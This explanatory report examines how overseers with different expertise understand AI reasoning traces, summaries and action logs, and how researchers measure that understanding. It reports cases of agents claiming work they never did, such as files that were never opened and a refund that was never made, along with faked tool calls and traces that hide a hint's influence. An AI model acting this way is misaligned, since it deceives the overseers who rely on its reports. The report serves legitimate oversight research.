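# How overseers with different expertise understand AI reasoning and explanations

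## What does an overseer see, and what counts as understanding it?

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system is operating as intended and steps in when it isn't. Someone who checks a single output or record is usually called a reviewer. Overseers usually have more to go on than the system's answer. Developers may give them explanations, written reasoning, logs of the system's actions and, mostly in research, readings of its internal activity. Whether this material helps depends partly on what it contains and partly on what the overseer already knows.

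Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its payments service. An engineer asks an AI agent to review the 221 source files and write one page for or against release. The agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, opening files and running commands. It recommends release and states that it has read every file, but it never opened some of them. A reviewer has to accept the recommendation or send it back.

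*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a release check of this kind as one of five test scenarios, with four defects planted in the code. One defect is that an entry point for batches of accounts authorises only the first account in the batch. The paper calls the agent's statement an overclaim, meaning a final response that asserts an action, or a degree of completion, that the agent's own record contradicts. The definition doesn't depend on intent, and it applies even if the recommendation happens to be right. If an agent doesn't mention the unopened files at all, that is an omission instead, which leaves the reviewer hardly better off.

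### The evidence, from the answer inward

The reviewer first sees the answer, here the one-page recommendation. The model generates it piece by piece, like all its text, and a sentence about work the agent did looks the same as one about work it skipped. Sometimes an external record shows whether the work was done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, while the airline's database records neither. Anyone with access to the database can refute that claim without reading the agent's reasoning. A code review leaves no such record, so the reviewer must either look for defects personally or find out how the agent worked.

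One way to learn why a model made a recommendation is to ask it. The model then writes an explanation as a continuation of text that already includes its answer. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the explanation matches what led to the recommendation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank evidence about a model's reasoning by how close it is to the computation, and place the explanation shown in an interface or report farthest from it. Such an explanation may put clarity, company policy or persuasion ahead of accuracy.

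Many current models also write a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher stresses that the mechanism is ordinary: developers train the model to write its working in a scratchpad before the final answer, special markers separate the two, and software sends the scratchpad through its own channel. The same model therefore generates both the full trace and the answer.

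Reviewers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. In its developer documentation, Anthropic describes the visible "thinking" text of its Claude models as a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and many of the models omit even the summary unless a developer requests it. According to Anthropic's earlier guide *extended thinking*, a different model from the one that answers writes the summary, and the summary's first lines are more detailed than the rest. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only summarised reasoning. By contrast, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral show raw reasoning to both developers and ordinary users, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which surveys seven providers as of March 2026. The survey also lists Anthropic as returning raw reasoning to developers, but Anthropic's own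 documentation contradicts this and is the better evidence.

Summarising a model's reasoning can make it harder to judge the model's confidence. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may drop hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, and may add coherence that the original lacked. Summaries can also be empty, as they often were for the OpenAI models in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases. The researchers did not score the summaries because they considered a summary to be at most a compressed and possibly inaccurate digest of the reasoning.

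The model chooses the agent's actions, but the software that runs the agent normally writes the action log, so the log is hard to place on a scale of closeness to the computation. The log records each command, such as opening a file, running code or filling in a form, and what came back. It shows in detail what the agent did, which is what the reviewer of the payments release most needs to know, but little about why. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools includes at least one line that occurs in no other file; naming the file in a command is not enough. Under that rule, a reviewer can check the statement "I read every file" by comparing the list of files with the list of those touched.

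Logs can also mislead an overseer. An agent's transcript usually mixes recorded actions with the agent's running commentary, and a hurried reader may mistake one for the other. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade computer-using agents, contains a case in which the commentary makes a task look finished although a required command never appears in the terminal. A log can also show that an agent opened a file without showing whether it checked the contents properly. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a defective mathematical proof to approve, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified the proof. A log of those runs would still show that the model had opened the right file. An agent may also be able to tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of a 2026 incident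 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In that incident, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

Of the things an overseer can see, the model's internal activity is closest to the computation. Interpretability specialists, who study the inside of neural networks, search this activity for features, which are patterns they link to concepts. They can also draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output for one input. Few reviewers of a software release will ever see one. Anyone who reads such a graph relies on the analysis that produced it, including the names someone gave the features.

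### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a text. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question because the prompt says an expert favours B. If its trace argues for B in four tidy steps and never mentions the expert, the trace is legible but unfaithful. The trace might instead read "exp: B. no own chk. B.", which a stranger would struggle to follow but which gives the real reason.

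Readers can judge legibility by reading the text, but not faithfulness, which is a relation between the text and something they do not see. Under Li and colleagues' demanding standard, a step is faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes what the step states and that encoding helps cause the output. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses a more practical standard, based on how far the written reasoning is necessary and sufficient for reaching the answer. It also treats faithfulness and legibility as closely related, and the two may well improve together. They are still distinct, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) warns that a longer or more polished trace may not report the computation that determined the answer.

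The wording of a reasoning step can reveal little about how much the step affects the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took a model's long trace on a geometry problem and had the model finish the solution many times from successive points, counting how often it reached its original answer. One step mentioned a possible error in the problem setup, and a later one mentioned a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The earlier step left the chance of reaching the original answer unchanged, while the later one, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Both steps are legible and read alike, so a reader has no obvious way to tell which one mattered.

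Part of the difficulty may come from treating the trace as a message. Du and colleagues cite a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat it instead as an external store for the state of a computation. On this view, a trace is more like rough working in the margin of an exam paper than a letter to the examiner, and being in English doesn't guarantee that it informs anyone. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee truth either, because a trace can accurately record bad reasoning.

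### Comprehension and enabledness

"Understanding" varies in kind, as the evidence does. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023; XAI is short for explainable AI) distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. The paper's example is a short program that prints a counting song about 99 bottles. The program repeats a block of lines as long as a counter is above zero, lowering the counter by one each time. A person with shallow comprehension knows what the program prints and under what condition the block repeats. Deeper comprehension includes seeing how the falling counter ends the repetition and noticing that the program will at some point print the ungrammatical "1 bottles". A person with shallow enabledness can make the song start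 at 77, while fixing "1 bottles" requires deep enabledness.

An overseer can have comprehension without enabledness, or enabledness without comprehension. Native speakers of English use "she is reading" and "she reads" correctly without being able to state the rule, while a student of the language may know the rule and still make mistakes in conversation. In the release check, comprehension includes knowing that a summary is not the trace and that an agent's report can differ from its log. Enabledness is being able to list the opened files from the log, find the missing ones, and refuse the recommendation until somebody has read them. A reviewer who can explain overclaiming but still signs the page has not protected anyone.

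Overseers may still need comprehension as well as a routine. Buschmeier and colleagues hold that really deep enabledness nearly always rests on some comprehension, because it includes adapting to unfamiliar situations. Such a situation could arise in the payments case. Some agents hand part of the reading to subagents, which are further copies or other models working under the main agent's direction, and the software may store the subagents' actions in separate records. A reviewer who has memorised "compare the report with the log" will then check the main log and wrongly accuse the agent of skipping files that a subagent read. To correct the routine, the reviewer must know which actions the main log records.

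People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish subjective understanding, how well people think they have understood, from objective understanding, how well they actually have, and expect the gap to be wider for comprehension than for enabledness. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from the cognitive sciences that suggests why the gap exists. Under that definition, learners fill holes in a mental model until it seems sufficient, and it can seem sufficient too early. Comprehension shows only in what a person can do with it, so researchers need tasks as well as questionnaires to detect it.

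### Four kinds of expertise

Li and colleagues define monitorability relative to a class of observers. It is roughly how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing, so the same trace may be enough for one reader but not for another. At least four kinds of expertise contribute to this difference, so dividing readers into experts and novices is too simple.

AI expertise is training or experience in building and analysing machine-learning models. Interpretability research is a speciality within AI, and an engineer who trains models may never have read an attribution graph. Subject expertise is knowledge of the field that the answer is about, such as payments software, medicine or law. Practice with one tool or system gives a person more specific knowledge, such as where a particular agent keeps its subagents' records or which part of its display is a summary.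 A person can learn this on the job with no formal training in AI.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) sorts knowledge by type and objects to any single scale from novice to expert, because such a scale hides which skill it measures. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from lived experience. Each type can concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the wider social setting. For example, a data scientist and a hospital nurse might both count as "users" of a diagnostic system, but the data scientist may know the model's mathematics and nothing about the ward, while the nurse may remember an earlier patient whose symptoms looked just like the current patient's.

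The kind of expertise a reviewer needs depends on the flaw. In a case from Li and colleagues, a model examined a C program and reported a security hole. Its argument was that null characters inside a string would make the program underestimate the string's length and then copy too much text into too little memory. The argument reads well, and a jury of three language models accepted it unanimously. It is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the reserved memory is large enough (unless the size calculation itself overflows). A reviewer needs to know C to reject the argument, and knowing how language models work is no substitute. Knowledge of AI matters more when the reasoning on the screen is a summary written by a second model, because an excellent payments engineer without AI training has no particular reason to suspect this.

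Buschmeier and colleagues describe a bank customer in a similar position, who knows how to read a counterfactual explanation (a statement of what change to the application would have altered the decision) but knows little about lending. Such a mix of skill and inexperience is normal because much of expertise consists of categories particular to a field. In classic research they cite, experts sorted physics problems by the principle that solves them, while novices sorted them by the objects mentioned in the text. Learning to see those principles doesn't teach someone to see what is missing from an agent's log.

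Some knowledge does carry over. Suresh and colleagues mention clinicians who wanted a primer on AI but already knew from other medical technology that a model's output would be imperfect, and who could propose cases to test it on. For the same reason, labels such as "novice" in published studies need care. Schmude and colleagues define AI novices as people with little or no expertise in machine learning, and one type of focus group in their study of an employment-prediction system consisted of domain experts. That definition is sensible for a study of public deliberation about AI, but it means that a person with decades of experience in employment services can appear in the results as a novice. A reader who wants to know whether subject expertise helps has to check the participants' backgrounds.

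## How is an overseer's understanding measured?

Researchers measure understanding either by asking people how well they understand or by giving them a task. Participants may have to predict a model's output, find or fix a mistake, decide whether to take the model's advice, or say how confident they are in that decision. An explanation can improve results on one of these measures and leave the others unchanged, so a claim that an explanation "helps" is hard to interpret without knowing what the participants did.

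*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the job the system is meant for; for example, doctors diagnose patients. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, so researchers can recruit lay participants cheaply and in larger numbers. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores an explanation on a formal property, such as how few variables it includes. This score is evidence about understanding only if earlier studies with people have linked the property to understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which features of the real job a simplified task has to keep.

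### Self-rated understanding

A rating is the easiest measure to collect. Participants read an explanation and rate, often on a scale from 1 to 7, how well it shows why the system did what it did. The rating measures their impression of the explanation, but not whether they could use it.

People tend to feel that they understand mechanisms better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how some of the devices work, and then rate themselves again. The participants' second ratings were lower because they found steps they couldn't explain as they wrote. The illusion was weaker for procedures such as baking, which fits Buschmeier and colleagues' expectation that people misjudge their comprehension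 more than their enabledness.

The reviewer of the payments release could have the same illusion. After reading a tidy account of the agent's work, the reviewer might rate their own understanding six out of seven, then be unable to write down how the agent got from the files to its recommendation. Self-ratings of general skill are no more reliable, since self-rated AI literacy can fail to separate novices from experts.

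### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well a person given an explanation can predict what the model will do on a new input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested it in two ways on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were small neural networks that predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

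In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's answers and predicted its answers on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added, and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an edited version. One input was a film review that began "Pretty much sucks" but mentioned a funny moment or two, and the model rated it positive. The edit changed the opening to "Mostly just bothers" and kept the word "funny". Three of six predictions were right before participants saw explanations, and five of six were right after they saw explanations that identified "funny" as an important word.

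Such a test can easily flatter an explanation, and Hase and Bansal built in four controls against this:

- In the forward test, the explained inputs and the test inputs were different, because an explanation often gives away the answer to its own input.
- Participants first made predictions after seeing the examples without explanations, which gave a baseline.
- The model was right on only half of the inputs, so nobody could do well by working out the true answer and assuming that the model would agree.
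- Participants had to predict every time, since letting them skip inputs would favour explanations that apply to very few cases.

Under these conditions, most explanations made no clear difference. LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of the input counted for or against the answer, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of roughly 71%. A method that shows a similar past case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 9.5 points. The margins of error were nearly as large as the gains. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one positive result. Both gains therefore need to be replicated.

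The ratings did not reliably show which explanations helped people make correct predictions. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated, but it did not clearly improve predictions. For film reviews, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with anything from a 2.9-point fall to a 5.2-point rise in the chance of a correct prediction. Ratings may be weakly linked to usefulness, but a designer could not rely on that link.

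Even with better controls, simulatability doesn't measure whether an overseer can judge if the AI's output is right. A reviewer may correctly predict that an agent will recommend release whenever the automated tests pass, and still not know whether a particular release is safe.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) add another objection in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Prediction is a proxy task, a substitute for the decision people will actually make, and it forces them to study an explanation that they may barely look at when making their own decision. The researchers tested this in two online experiments with the same 24 pictures of meals. In one, participants predicted whether a simulated AI would judge a meal's fat content to be above a given level. In the other, participants made that judgement themselves with the AI's advice. The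 explanation was either a set of meals that the AI considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

Participants in the prediction experiment trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. Those who made the decision themselves trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, yet they recognised the AI's errors better when shown similar meals. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures it presented as similar revealed the mistake. A designer who relied on ratings from the decision task would have chosen the ingredient lists, with which people missed more errors. One experiment about food can't show how often people prefer the explanation that helps them less, but it does show that neither ratings nor proxy tasks can replace a test of the decision itself.

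### Finding an error and fixing it

Error detection is closer to an overseer's job. Researchers plant mistakes and count how many the participants catch. The count alone can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. A reviewer can also get credit for rejecting faulty work for the wrong reason, such as sending the payments release back over a harmless line without noticing that the code authorises only the first account in a batch.

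Asking overseers where the error is, not just whether there is one, rules out most lucky guesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with language models as the overseers. The models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, and about 98% of their correct rejections named the requirement that was actually broken. Researchers could apply the same check to human reviewers, but locating the error doesn't show that the explanation helped. A payments engineer might find the defect in the code without reading the agent's explanation, so the study also needs a group that gets no explanation.

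Choosing a correct fix is a harder test. Limiting every batch to one account would remove the flaw in the payments code but break the feature, while a good fix checks every account. A participant who picks the good fix probably understands the cause of the fault, although people can guess from a short list of options, and unrestricted trial and error can produce a fix that nobody can explain. People can also understand a fault without being able to fix it. For example, a lawyer may see exactly why a model's legal conclusion is wrong but not know how to change the model.

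Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, bring several of these measures together in a protocol of four tasks:

- For prediction, people see explanations of parts of a model and predict its behaviour on inputs they have not seen. The score is P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without).
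- For identification, they see faulty outputs and name the cause, with and without explanations, while researchers record accuracy and time.
- For intervention, they propose fixes. The related score is P(error fixed with explanation) − P(error fixed without).
- For agreement, several people write their own explanations, for instance of what a feature responds to, and researchers compare the results with each other and with machine-written ones.

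Researchers often measure agreement between two people with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance. If the two agree on 80% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. High agreement shows that people read an explanation the same way, but they may all be misreading it.

The protocol is a recommendation, not a result. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation interpretability researchers understand may be opaque to experts in the subject, and vice versa. A score from one group therefore doesn't measure the other group's understanding.

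### Reliance and confidence

Overseers usually have to accept or reject an AI system's output, and appropriate reliance means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs. The opposite failure, which Buçinca and colleagues call self-reliance, means ignoring correct ones. Studies need to report the two error rates separately, because participants who make different errors can have the same overall score. For example, if an AI is right on 18 of 24 questions, a participant who accepts all its answers scores 75%, as does one who ignores it and gets 18 right unaided. The first participant caught none of the AI's mistakes.

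Even with separate rates, researchers can't tell why a participant agreed, because someone who accepts a correct answer may have known it already. They can ask for the participant's own answer before showing the AI's and then count who switches, but asking first changes what they are measuring. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation.

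Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. If a reviewer says "90% sure" about 100 verdicts and 70 are correct, the reviewer is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Buçinca and colleagues report a finding by Green and Chen that participants who were more confident in their performance tended to do worse.

Good calibration is not enough for oversight. If 2% of records are bad, a reviewer who approves every record with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated but catches none of the bad ones. This reviewer's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), would be about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0.

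### Separating discernment from suspicion

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell bad work from good and how readily they call something bad. Let the hit rate H be the share of bad records that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F the share of good records flagged by mistake. The theory supposes that each record looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Bad records look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever lies beyond some cutoff. The calculation uses two formulas:

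d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, d', as the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the reviewer can't tell good records from bad ones. The criterion, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the groups. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging a record. The formulas assume that both groups have the same bell-shaped spread. If they don't, d' can shift when only the cutoff has moved.

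Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records are bad. One reviewer checks all the records, and an equally skilled reviewer checks them with a reassuring explanation beside each one.

| | Without explanation | With reassuring explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Bad records caught | 14 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 35 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12.5% | about 22% |
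| All verdicts that are right | 89.6% | about 95.5% |
| Sensitivity d' | about 1.8 | about 1.8 |
| Criterion c | about 0.38 | about 0.90 |

The second reviewer is more accurate because they are more trusting, but they are no better at telling good records from bad. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the explanation helped, since approving everything would raise accuracy further, to 98%. The extra trust avoids about 63 needless investigations but lets four more bad records through, so it does more harm than good if missing one bad record is worse than about 16 needless investigations. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general rule that the best cutoff depends on how common bad cases are, on sensitivity, and on the harms and benefits of each outcome.

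Explanations can also make an overseer more suspicious. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the language models caught nearly all the flawed recommendations, with or without an account of the checking. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. People may react differently from language models.

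In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A lower criterion meant that participants were more willing to say the theme was present. Participants who received a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than those working alone, and the difference was 0.34 for those who also received an explanation. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Participants who explored the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those working alone.

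Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge didn't predict their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the shift in criterion. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about doctors or engineers. Still, it is a reason to measure sensitivity and criterion separately when comparing experts with novices.

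In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose signal detection as a framework for human oversight in general. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and ask which features of the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and the tendency to report errors. Before scoring how well reviewers detect unfair outputs, somebody must choose a standard of fairness, and a reviewer's sensitivity (d') depends on that choice. Suppose a hiring system shortlists men more often than women. A reviewer who flags this scores a hit if fairness means equal shortlisting rates, but perhaps a false alarm if it means treating equally qualified applicants alike.

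### From laboratory tasks to real oversight

To measure how well overseers detect errors, someone must know which cases are wrong. In an experiment, the researchers know because they planted the errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of the European Union's AI law, points out that an important share of an overseer's tasks has no stable correct outcome. In hiring, for example, it is unclear whether an overseer at the company using a system must adopt the provider's idea of fairness. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems the only workable way to prove that an overseer deferred too much to the system.

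Failures are also much rarer at work than in experiments. Half of the recommendations that Chen and colleagues used were flawed, because researchers need enough errors to count. With only 20 bad records, a reviewer who catches 14 could have a true hit rate from about 48% to 85%. That range includes the reassured reviewer's 50% in the worked example, so it would take many more records to tell the two reviewers apart. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, cite human-factors research in which error detection breaks down when a system is highly reliable, because people become complacent and their attention fades.

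A short session cannot reproduce those conditions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found the approach frustrating and ineffective. Overseers in real jobs may monitor a system for long periods, and the work can become monotonous, so a 20-minute test reveals little about their attention after several uneventful weeks.

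Organisations can test overseers on the job by inserting known failures into their ordinary work, as airport security does when it adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. The organisation then knows the right answer for those cases, but it can only test for kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, suggest comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight, and recording how long overseers take to resolve a problem. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources.

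Without planted failures, an organisation may be unable to work out a reviewer's hit rate. Someone usually investigates the flagged records, so the organisation can learn that 12.5% of the flags were right. But nobody may ever recheck the records the reviewer approved, and the hit rate depends on how many failures are among them.

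## Do people understand the reasoning that a model writes out?

A reasoning trace usually looks easy to follow. It typically contains a restatement of the problem, a calculation, a doubt, another calculation and an answer, mostly in ordinary sentences. Readers often feel they can tell which remark led to which. To test whether they are right, researchers need to know how the parts of the trace affected one another, which they can find out by changing the text and seeing what the model writes next.

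### Which sentence led to this one?

An experiment published in 2025 tested this with 80 people. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had solved school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a third model divided their reasoning traces into sentences. The researchers chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the original model write the target again from the remaining text before it. They turned off the randomness in the model's output and kept the hardware the same, so that only the deletion could change the result. A language model rated how close the new sentence was in meaning to the original, from 1 (completely different) to 10 (identical). If the two differed a lot, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

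Each of the 50 questions showed a problem, the reasoning trace up to a highlighted target, and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose deletion substantially changed the target. As a hint, they saw the first few words the model wrote after that sentence was deleted.

Participants answered 29.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Someone who guessed every answer would usually score between 13% and 37%, so a few participants were probably not just guessing.

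Nothing the researchers recorded about the participants predicted who scored higher. The 37 people with a STEM background scored about the same as the 31 without one. Education level, how often people used AI tools, and whether they had seen reasoning traces before made no significant difference. Participants took 52 seconds per question on average, and slower answers were no more accurate. How well participants expected to do was unrelated to their scores.

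Pooling the answers helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on one answer, which is far more agreement than guessing would produce. The majority was right on ten of those questions, where chance would give about six. That is 40%, the figure in the body of the paper, though the abstract gives 42%. Readers evidently share ideas about how the parts of a trace depend on each other, but those ideas often don't match the actual dependencies in the model's text.

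In one question, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. DeepSeek-R1 begins its trace with "Okay, let's see", calculates that a discounted glass costs $3 and a pair $8, and reaches a total of $64. The target is the next sentence, "Wait, is that right?" The most popular choice was the sentence that calculates the discounted price, which makes sense if doubt about a total comes from the figures behind it. The right answer was "Okay, let's see". Without this filler, the model went straight to its conclusion and raised no doubt, whereas removing the price calculation left the doubt much the same.

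Participants did much better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that those questions included sentences that looked decisive but weren't. Each model supplied only about half of the questions, so the gap may be due as much to the particular questions as to the models.

### What the low score proves

The experiment is good evidence that people can't see these dependencies by reading, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model got its answer. In the glasses problem, the model had already calculated the correct answer, $64, before it reached the target sentence. The deletion determined whether the model voiced a doubt at that point. A reviewer who pointed to the discounted price would have given a reasonable explanation of where the $64 came from, which is not the question the experiment tested.

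Readers can also be marked wrong for a sensible answer when the trace repeats a fact. Another problem states that Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. In the target sentence, the model sets up the multiplication of 4 by 20. Most participants who agreed on an answer chose an early sentence that gives the "four times". It was marked wrong because the trace repeats that fact just before the target, so the model would still have the information if the early sentence were removed. The correct answer was the sentence that gives Seattle's 20 sheep, although the multiplication uses both facts.

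The lack of randomness may exaggerate some effects. At these settings, the model always writes the most likely next word. If two openings for a sentence are almost equally likely, a trivial edit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the sentence then follows from that opening. A tiny change in the model's probabilities can therefore change the wording completely. Running the model many times from the same point with randomness turned on would show whether this had happened.

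The researchers conclude that a lack of expertise doesn't explain the failure and that even exceptional ability gives no advantage, but their sample can't support claims that strong. The results make it unlikely that STEM graduates have a large advantage on this task. However, a chemistry degree is not AI expertise, and the researchers didn't record whether any participants had built or analysed a language model. An interpretability specialist might know that a filler phrase can affect a later self-check, or might do no better than anyone else.

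The use of school arithmetic is also a limitation. The researchers chose easy problems so that participants could concentrate on the links between sentences. But these problems are also easy for the models, which may have little need for much of the trace.

### Steps that change the answer

Du and colleagues measure the effect of a step on the final answer instead of on the next sentence. Let s be the question together with the trace so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model, if it continues from s, ends with the answer it originally gave. The importance of the step is the change it makes to that chance:

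A(s, a) = V(s + a) − V(s)

This quantity is called the advantage in reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. V(s) is the expected reward if the model earns 1 for reaching its original answer and 0 for any other answer. The geometry step where the model found a wrong sign has an advantage of about 0.42.

Du and colleagues estimated V(s) from 50 continuations at each point in the trace. With so few, comparing two neighbouring points can reliably detect only a change of at least about 28 percentage points, so the researchers pooled the points within each stretch of the trace where V(s) stayed level. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that V(s) changed by more than 0.1 there, and if they could locate the change at that one step.

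Consequential steps were rare. They made up 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote on a mixture of mathematics problems, and about 0.5% when its thinking mode was on, which makes it write far longer traces. A 300-step trace, typical of that mode on competition problems, would contain one or two such steps.

Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could find these steps from the text. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step, and estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained on thousands of measured steps did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer. When they flagged the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, between 55% and 60% of the flags were right, close to the limit set by the noise.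 On traces that ended in a correct answer, only 8% to 16% of the flags were right, against a limit of about 72%.

Judges may do well on wrong answers without understanding the mathematics, because the consequential step in those traces is often the one where the model states its final answer, and they can learn to flag that step. In a correct solution, the consequential step is where the model found out how to solve the problem, which is what a reader would most like to know.

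All of these judges were language models, so the study is only indirect evidence about human overseers. If a model trained on the task can't find the steps that mattered, a person reading a trace for the first time probably can't either. However, the judges' failure doesn't prove that the text lacks the information. The models that wrote the traces were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

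A step can also be essential to the argument and have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a long true-or-false expression. The solution needs the value of each part, but if the model is strong enough to get every part right from wherever it starts, no single step changes its chance of reaching the answer. A reviewer who calls such a step important is right about the logic, but advantage measures where the outcome was still open and what settled it.

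Du and colleagues classified each response by how its chance of reaching a correct answer changed as the reasoning progressed. In 24% of responses without thinking mode, and 61% with it, that chance was above one half at the first step and stayed above it. Longer reasoning went with better results mainly because the model more often had a good chance from the start, and much less because it recovered partway through. Consequential steps were also least common on the easier collections of problems, including GSM8K. The experiment with 80 participants took its problems from GSM8K, so the participants had to explain the kind of trace in which the text may matter least.

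Wrong answers don't always have a decisive step either. When Qwen3-1.7B gave a wrong answer in thinking mode, its chance of ending at that answer had risen gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. There may therefore be no single sentence where a reviewer can locate the mistake.

A model's written reasoning can read like an open-minded discussion even when the answer is already fixed. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 posts by people asking whether they had been in the wrong, and chose posts whose writers most readers had condemned. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the share of answers that cleared the writer rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

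In one post, a man had made a colleague cry by insulting her after she kept making advances. When the prompt included the expert's view, the model was almost certain to clear him from the first sentence of its trace. It still wrote several paragraphs weighing his intentions against her distress, and mentioned the expert only once, near the end. A reader would think the decision was close and openly argued. The trace would also pass a common test of faithfulness, which checks whether the model admits to having used a hint.

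### Right answers from invalid traces

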